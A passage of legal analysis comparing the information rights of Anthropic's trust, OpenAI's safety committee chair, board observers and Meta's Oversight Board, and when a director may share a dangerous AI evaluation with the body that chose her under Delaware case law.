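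The trust may not be able to count on a majority. The Tech Portal reports that the Class T share elects four of the seven directors. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors by itself, the other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to the seventh director's appointment or removal.

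Head Topics is a secondhand source, so this detail needs checking against the filing. It is consistent with the cover of the S-1, where Anthropic says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Reuters reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. If Head Topics is right, the trustees would need the cooperation of people close to management to fill the deciding seat, which they would need most in a dispute with management.

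The trust had already lost its majority before the listing because one of its seats was vacant. As of early October 2026, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by other stockholders, and one trust seat that had been empty since May. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three trust-elected directors had voted to make him produce a report and the other three had opposed it, he could have broken the tie himself. Any one of the trust-elected directors could still have demanded the report under section 220(d).

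#### Who can change the trust's terms

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust's rights, including its agreements with the company. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last method a failsafe, and the supermajority it requires grows over time.

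According to the 2024 analysis of the charter, amending its provisions on the trust also required the votes of at least 75 percent of the board. That would protect the trust well once its own directors held most of the seats, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent changes to the separate trust agreement.

The founders' new voting power may have weakened the trust's position. They jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The chief executive and the president can't do this by themselves, because each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). They would need the support of at least two of the other five founders, as well as the employees.

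Still, if Mowshowitz is right, a group that includes the company's top managers could rewrite the terms on which the trustees supervise them. A director's rights are more secure, because only Delaware's legislature can change section 220(d).

#### If the company refuses a trustee

The trustees could sue for breach of the information agreement, and a court could order the company to hand over what it had promised. The outcome would depend on the contract's wording. The rule that puts the burden of proof on the company when it refuses a director's request for information would not apply.

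The trustees also have less formal options, such as electing directors who would insist on the information or complaining publicly. Anthropic's (2026) annual public benefit report ends with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees wrote there that management had refused to give them a safety finding, it would badly embarrass the company, especially now that it has public stockholders. But Anthropic publishes the report, and the trustees may have promised to keep some matters confidential.

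The trustees' duties differ from a director's. Trustees must use their powers to serve the trust's purpose, and the company and certain groups of long-term stockholders can sue if they don't. Delaware law may also treat the trust as a controlling stockholder because it can elect a majority of the board, and controlling stockholders owe the company limited duties.

### OpenAI's committee chair

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a director of the nonprofit parent and an observer at the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the for-profit's. The memorandum named Zico Kolter as chair when OpenAI's restructuring took effect.

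The memorandum gives the chair "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings" at the for-profit company. The chair also receives whatever the for-profit company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security, which covers both AI and artificial general intelligence.

These terms contain no exception for hazardous information, trade secrets or legal advice, so management can't easily give a report to the for-profit company's directors but withhold it from the chair because its contents are dangerous.

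But the information term covers only what management has "shared with the PBC Board". If the chief executive in the running example told the board only that the model had "passed review with added safeguards", the chair would be entitled only to that statement. A director of the for-profit company could demand the underlying report under section 220(d), but the observation term gives the chair no similar right.

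He has other ways to get the evaluation. Under the memorandum, his committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, so it could refuse to approve a model until its members had read the evaluation. A refusal would be much harder than a lawyer's letter for a chief executive to ignore if he or she wanted to launch on schedule.

The nonprofit's right of access to the for-profit company's staff, research and models gives him another way to get information. If the two companies disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The only stated limit on access to advanced research is that the arrangements must preserve the value of the intellectual property. Management could cite that limit to insist on a secure room, but it would struggle to use it to justify refusing access entirely.

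The chair is a director of the nonprofit, so he can inspect its records under section 220(d). If the evaluation exists only in the for-profit company's files, he might have to show that the nonprofit controls those files. The access agreement would help him show that.

The chair owes the nonprofit loyalty and care and must act in support of its mission, but he owes the for-profit company no director's duties because he is not one of its directors. The obvious purpose of this arrangement is that someone who attends the meetings without sharing responsibility for profits may find it easier to object to a launch.

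The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so the chair might not be able to enforce it personally. If the for-profit company shut the chair out of a meeting, the attorney general could sue in the state court in San Francisco, which hears disputes over the memorandum. The chair would do better to have the nonprofit's board act, since it can remove the for-profit company's directors. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so OpenAI's management can't withdraw the chair's access by itself.

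### Board observers

Investors often negotiate the right to send an observer to board meetings. The observer hears the discussion and usually gets the same papers as the directors, but has no vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024.

A federal appeals court explained how observers differ from directors in *Obasi Investment Ltd. v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019). Tibet sold shares to the public in 2011 without disclosing that its operating subsidiary had defaulted on a bank loan. Investors sued two nonvoting observers whom the firm that handled the sale had placed on the board. Federal securities law makes directors and anyone who performs "similar functions" liable for false statements in such an offering. The investors argued that the observers performed similar functions, and the company's offering document had warned that they might significantly influence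 the board.

The court ruled for the observers, finding that their influence over the directors did not make them directors. They couldn't vote on the company's business, the stockholders couldn't vote them out, and they were loyal to the firm that had chosen them.

*Obasi* concerned liability under a federal statute, so it doesn't decide what an observer may read under Delaware law. But observers have no claim to a director's access for the same reason they escape a director's liability. They lack a director's responsibilities, and the right to information comes with those responsibilities.

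A board observer's access depends on the contract. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group for investors, publishes a model investors' rights agreement that many startups use as a starting point. Under its observer clause, the company invites the investor's representative to all board meetings and gives him the notices, minutes and other materials that it gives the directors, which he must keep confidential.

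The company may withhold any information, or exclude him from any part of a meeting, in several situations:

- His access could damage the company's attorney-client privilege.
- It could lead to the disclosure of trade secrets.
- It could create a conflict of interest.
- The investor or its representative is a competitor.

The first ground shows how much weaker an observer's position is than a director's. Unlike a director, an observer is not a joint client of the company's lawyers, so letting an observer hear their advice might allow the company's opponents in court to demand it too.

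The model clause doesn't mention information hazards, but its trade-secret exception probably makes that unnecessary. An evaluation report may well contain trade secrets, such as the company's test methods or the weaknesses of an unreleased model, and the company only has to show that access "could" lead to their disclosure. A chief executive who withheld a report out of real concern about a weapon could rely on this exception and would probably win. The exception could also be used to avoid an awkward question from an investor, and the observer would have trouble proving that this was the motive.

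An investor with enough bargaining power can narrow the clause, for example by requiring the company to act on a lawyer's advice, withhold only the sensitive part of a document, or tell the observer when it has withheld something. The notice requirement matters most for a dangerous-capability finding, since an observer can't object to an omission they don't know about. If the company breaks the agreement, the investor can sue. The right to appoint an observer usually ends when the company lists its shares.

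Like OpenAI's committee chair, an observer depends on what the board receives. If management gives the directors a one-sentence summary, the standard clause entitles the observer only to that summary.

### An outside council with published terms

AI companies usually announce the members of their advisory councils but say little about what those members may read. Meta has published much more about its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta promises to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, while the board's broader recommendations are advisory. Although the board isn't an AI safety council, its terms are a useful model because they cover refusals of information and outsiders can see how they worked.

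The Oversight Board's charter lets it ask Meta for information reasonably required for its deliberations, a standard similar to the one for Anthropic's trustees. Under the board's bylaws, Meta may decline a request if the information isn't reasonably required, if providing it isn't technically feasible, if attorney-client privilege covers it, or if there are legal, privacy, safety or data protection concerns.

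The word "safety" in Meta's terms comes close to an exception for hazardous information. If an AI company copied these terms, their ordinary meaning would let it refuse to show its council a biological-weapon evaluation.

When the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven of them and part of two more. The unanswered questions included some about how the design of Facebook's news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The Oversight Board couldn't make the company answer, but it published its decision and said which subjects Facebook had declined to discuss.

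The Oversight Board had a worse problem with cross-check, a program that gave some prominent users' posts extra review before Facebook removed them. Facebook had told the board that the program applied to only a small number of decisions. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported how large it was, the board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook admitted that describing the number as small had been misleading. The board's right to ask questions did not protect it from a misleading reassurance, and the same right would not protect a director who believed that a model had "passed review".

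The Oversight Board's main remedy is publicity, which works reasonably well because the board publishes its own decisions. Even its power over individual posts rests on a carefully worded promise. In the board's published trust agreement, the trust's funders commit that they and their platforms "intend to follow" its decisions on content (Oversight Board, 2023).

A council at an AI company would be weaker if its members had signed strict confidentiality agreements, because they could resign but might not be able to explain why. Before joining, a prospective member should ask for three terms in writing: notice whenever the company withholds something, a named person outside management who can review that decision, and permission to say publicly that the company withheld something. None of these terms would require the company to reveal the hazardous details.

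### The terms compared

| | Source of access | Grounds for refusal | Duties owed | Remedy | Who can amend the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Section 220(d) | Improper purpose; for legal advice, also a prior agreement, a special committee or adversity | Loyalty and care, to the corporation and its stockholders | Suit in the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove an improper purpose | Delaware's legislature |
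| Anthropic's trustees | Information agreement, charter notices, and section 220 as a stockholder | Customer confidentiality, clearly unreasonable expense, and possibly others | To the trust's purpose; possibly limited duties as a controlling stockholder | Contract suit, stockholder's suit, or a change of directors | Trustees with the stockholders, or a large stockholder supermajority without the trustees |
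| OpenAI's committee chair, at the for-profit company | Memorandum with California's attorney general | None stated, but the term covers only what the for-profit company's board receives | To the nonprofit and its mission | Suit by the attorney general, or pressure from the committee and the nonprofit's board | The attorney general and the nonprofit, together |
| Board observer under the model clause | Contract with the investor | Privilege, trade secrets, conflict of interest, or ties to a competitor | Confidentiality under the contract; otherwise loyal to the investor | Contract suit by the investor | The company and the investors, as the contract provides |
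| Meta's Oversight Board | Charter and bylaws | Not reasonably required, not feasible, privileged, or legal, privacy, safety or data protection concerns | To its role under the charter | Mainly publicity | Those whom its governing documents name, including Meta for some terms |

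## Whether a director may tell the body that chose her

Management may trust a director and still worry about the people she talks to. If an investor or a trust put her on the board, it may expect to hear what she learns there. Suppose the outside director in the example reads the biological-weapon evaluation and passes it to four trustees. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 6.8 percent with seven readers (the director and six employees) to 10.5 percent with eleven.

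Delaware law lets some directors share confidential information with the body that chose them. Whether a director may do so depends mainly on how she got her seat and what she agreed to when she took it.

### The duty of confidentiality

A director's duty of loyalty requires her to protect the company's confidential information, even if she has never signed a confidentiality agreement. Laster warned that directors who represent investors share information "at their own risk". They can be liable if they use it, or let someone else use it, for an improper purpose.

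Delaware judges have accepted since 1992 that a director who represents an investor may normally tell the investor what she learns. Investors often want a board seat so that someone can watch how the company is doing, and the seat would be much less useful if that person couldn't report back.

### The sunroof joint venture

In 2000, Webasto Sunroofs, a Delaware company that sold car sunroofs in North America, asked the Court of Chancery to let a director read its records only if he kept them from the stockholder that had chosen him. Jacobs, who had also decided the Cordant case, refused in *Franz-Josef Kortum and Webasto AG Fahrzeugtechnik v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc* (FindLaw). The German firm Webasto AG and the car-parts maker Magna each owned half of the company and chose three of its six directors. Magna ran the company day to day and controlled its records.

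In 1998 the company made a profit of $2.1 million, though it had budgeted for $21 million. Franz-Josef Kortüm, Webasto AG's chief executive and one of the company's three directors, wanted to know why. Magna agreed to an audit but later refused it. In May 1999 Webasto AG sued to end the joint venture, and two weeks later Kortüm demanded the records.

The company conceded that he, as a director, could see everything he had asked for, but only if he promised not to share it with Webasto AG. It said Webasto AG planned to compete with it and would use the records to do so.

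Jacobs found this condition unreasonable. Kortüm owed duties to both companies, and unless those duties conflicted, he would have to tell Webasto AG what he found. Magna had to prove a conflict, and most of its evidence was speculation about what Webasto AG might do later. Webasto AG also had little reason to harm a business that supplied a quarter of its profits.

Jacobs did impose two limits. First, he held Kortüm and Webasto AG to Kortüm's testimony that he would tell Hollandia nothing. Webasto AG owned Hollandia, which already competed with the joint venture in selling aftermarket sunroofs. Second, he allowed disclosure only to Webasto AG's own personnel and to people helping with the inspection. He encouraged Kortüm to promise not to tell other outsiders but did not require the promise, because the court had to presume that a director would respect the company's confidences.

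The danger that justified a restriction came from one identifiable recipient, so Jacobs excluded that recipient and let the director read the records.

### One brain at FairXchange

Ira Weiss, the director FairXchange's stockholders removed the day after he demanded documents, was also a partner in a venture capital firm and managed two of its funds, which owned about 15 percent of FairXchange. After Coinbase bought the company, the funds asked the court to determine what their shares had been worth. FairXchange refused to give them the legal advice from Weiss's time on the board and told them to destroy any privileged material he had already given them.

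Laster ruled for the funds. A company can claim privilege only over advice that it reasonably expected to stay confidential, and he held that FairXchange could not have expected Weiss to keep its advice from funds he managed. Weiss couldn't forget what he knew as a director when he worked as a fund manager. The company's law firm had also told him that its clients included "your firm and you as a board member".

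The ruling decided what the company could withhold in a lawsuit. It did not give every investor a right to demand documents from a director. Companies can still change the usual expectation, often by contract.

### The Icahn nominee at Illumina

The investor Carl Icahn tried to extend this reasoning to a director with weaker ties to the stockholders who had backed him. Fioravanti (2024) rejected the attempt in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*.

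Illumina, which makes equipment for genetic analysis, had bought the cancer-testing company GRAIL for $8 billion while European regulators were still reviewing the deal. The regulators later fined Illumina €432 million. Three entities that Icahn controlled bought about 1.4 percent of Illumina's stock and nominated three candidates for its board. The stockholders elected one of them, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company.

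Teno, an Illumina director, gave Icahn privileged and confidential board information, and the Icahn entities used it to write a complaint against nine current and former directors. Illumina asked the court to strike the passages based on that information. The Icahn entities argued that everyone knew Teno worked for Icahn, so nobody could have expected him to keep the information from them. He had told a fellow director at a board dinner that he gave Icahn "the important stuff", and the director hadn't objected.

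Fioravanti struck the passages. The Icahn entities had no contractual right to a board seat and too few votes to control the election. Teno worked for their affiliate, but he didn't run the entities and wasn't their fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another's interests first.

Teno had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing confidential information except as his duties required. The website where he read the board papers carried a similar notice. The Icahn entities pointed out that they had filed the complaint confidentially, but Fioravanti answered that keeping the information from the public didn't entitle them to use it.

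In *Icahn Partners LP v. Francis deSouza* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court refused an early appeal without ruling on whether Fioravanti was right, so Fioravanti's decision remains a trial court decision. That decision also concerned what the Icahn entities could put in their complaint, not whether Teno owed Illumina damages.

### The test

Fioravanti read the earlier cases as allowing a director to share confidential or privileged information with a stockholder in either of two situations:

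- The stockholder put her on the board, using a contractual right or its own voting power.
- She also controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties.

For a director to share information with a stockholder, the stockholder must have the power to appoint her or "control her election", unless she owes it a separate fiduciary duty (Faegre Drinker, 2024). Nominating a candidate whom other stockholders then elect is not enough. Fioravanti did not rule out other situations in which a director could share information, and he acknowledged that Delaware has no bright-line rule.

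Kortüm and Weiss each satisfied both parts of the test, while Teno satisfied neither. A director elected by a trust who is not one of its trustees satisfies only the first part.

### Applying it to Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects Anthropic's Class T directors through its own voting power. A Class T director who isn't a trustee doesn't normally owe the trust fiduciary duties. She may therefore be free, but not obliged, to tell the trustees about a dangerous finding, whereas Kortüm's job at Webasto AG would have required him to report back.

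This reasoning is less certain for the seventh board seat, which the trust can't fill alone if Head Topics is right. That director would have more influential backers than Teno did, but a similar legal position.

Anthropic could also argue that Class T directors are not the trust's representatives. In the Morgans case, Laster said a stockholder generally gets the same information as its director when everyone understands that the director represents the stockholder. An investor that sends one of its partners to a board expects him to look after its money. Anthropic's trustees have no money in the company, and they may have chosen a director because she would think for herself.

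The trustees have a good case for being told what a director knows about the risks. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted a structure that would give its directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit. Trustees can't sensibly decide whether to keep a director who voted for a launch if she may not tell them what she knew about its risks. Anthropic says the trustees also advise its leaders on reducing the risks of AI, and they can't give much useful advice about a danger they haven't heard of.

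The trust's election right probably permits a Class T director to share a finding with the trustees, unless she has signed something that forbids it. But the earlier cases involved stockholders with money at stake, and a judge could decide that the reasoning doesn't extend to a trust.

The same test favors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which appoints all the directors of the for-profit company. Anyone who sits on both boards also satisfies the second part of the test, since she owes fiduciary duties to the nonprofit and can't set aside what she learned as a director of the company when she acts for the nonprofit.

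### Whether the information agreement displaces sharing

Management could argue that the parties intended the trustees' information agreement with Anthropic to be the only channel for giving the trustees company information. An exception allowing the company to keep customers' confidential information from the trustees would have little effect if a director could give them the same documents.

Magna made a similar argument in the sunroof case. The joint venture's shareholders agreement entitled Webasto AG to budgets and financial statements, and Magna said Webasto AG should get nothing more. Jacobs disagreed, because the agreement didn't make that list exclusive, and a stockholder gives up a statutory right only by saying so clearly. The agreement in the Cordant case also didn't address what the investor could learn from its director, and Jacobs did not treat the omission as a restriction.

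Management can fairly reply that a director's freedom to share is not a statutory right. Judges inferred it from what the parties would normally expect, so a contract might override it with less explicit wording than Jacobs required in the sunroof case. If the parties negotiated an agreement's exceptions carefully, that is some evidence that they expected the trustees to respect them.

The agreement probably doesn't stop a director from telling the trustees that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, or that the safeguards were weak. Her position is much worse if she gives the trustees a document that the company has already refused them under a valid exception. Fioravanti objected to Teno's disclosures partly because the Icahn entities had a pending request for records under section 220 and were using him to get around that process. A court could raise the same objection to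 trustees who used a director to get around their own contract.

### What a written policy would change

An express policy permitting or forbidding disclosure could settle most of this question. Illumina's code of conduct supported a conclusion that Fioravanti had largely reached on other grounds. But a policy could be decisive for a Class T director, who is probably allowed to share by default. Laster listed a confidentiality agreement first among the ways to change the usual expectation.

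But the director must have agreed to the ban. Teno had accepted Illumina's code in a questionnaire he completed as a candidate. If a board adopted a ban only after a Class T director had read an alarming report, she could say the trust had elected her on different terms. The majority could still argue that directors must follow reasonable company policies, and the cases don't settle who would win.

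Illumina's code made an exception for disclosures "required for the proper performance of your duties". A Class T director bound by those words might argue that keeping the trustees informed is one of her duties. A company that wants to prevent this should state in the policy that the exception does not cover the trust. If the trust wants the information, it should ask to be named as a permitted recipient. Torys' *Conditions for information sharing between directors and nominating shareholders* (2024) advises investors to get a clear contractual acknowledgment that their nominees may share information with them.

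A sensible policy would let directors discuss with the trustees a finding's severity, the safeguard results and any dissent, but not the model's answers or the successful prompts. It would not limit what the directors themselves may read.

Directors in California have another reason to want clear terms. The National Law Review's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* (2023) warns that the state's courts may let fewer people share in a company's legal advice than Laster did. It cites a 2020 California decision about a nonprofit's director.

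### Telling the trustees and telling the public

If a director told the trustees about the finding, they would have to keep it confidential. Fioravanti quoted an article that Laster co-wrote, which says a director may share information with the stockholder behind her, but neither of them may pass it outside that "silo". The trustees also couldn't buy or sell the company's shares based on the finding, because Delaware law treats a stockholder who receives such information as an insider.

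Good motives help a director less than she might expect, even if she thinks the public is in danger. In a Walmart case that Fioravanti discussed, an anonymous whistleblower had sent company documents to the stockholders' lawyers. The judge ordered the lawyers to return them, even though the whistleblower may have acted in good faith.

Fioravanti did say that his ruling shouldn't be read as forbidding a director to break privilege in every situation, and he mentioned a director who learns of a possible crime and feels compelled to call the police. That might cover a director who discovers that executives have lied to a regulator. It gives much less support to a director who sends a journalist an evaluation report because the company is planning a launch that is lawful but reckless. She would do better to take her concern to the other directors or, if her policy allows it, to the trustees,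 who can replace some of the board.

### Refusing access or restricting use

If management has good reason to think a director will pass a report on, courts usually restrict whom she may tell. Jacobs did this with Hollandia, and Laster did it in the Morgans case, where Kalisman got the documents after offering to keep them from his own fund.

A court may refuse access altogether if the director is really asking on behalf of someone whose interests conflict with the company's. Laster cited a 2010 ruling, *Gunther v. 5iSciences*, against a director who made an excessive request for the benefit of his venture capital firm. The firm wanted to buy the company, and the records would have helped it negotiate.

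The company created the trust partly to oversee whether its models are safe, so trustees who want to know that are not in that position. An investor that also owns a large stake in a rival AI company is closer to that position. Even then, a judge would probably start by ordering the director not to tell the investor, and would deny her the report only if there were evidence that she meant to ignore the order.

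The hazard does justify stricter conditions than Jacobs imposed. He was worried about lost sunroof sales, which money could compensate for. A court might reasonably forbid the director to share the model's answers with anyone, even trustees who could lawfully hear the rest. If the four trustees needed to see the report, they could read it in the company's secure room. If each of them added a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a leak, the overall risk would rise from 6.8 percent to about 7.2 percent, instead of 10.5 percent.
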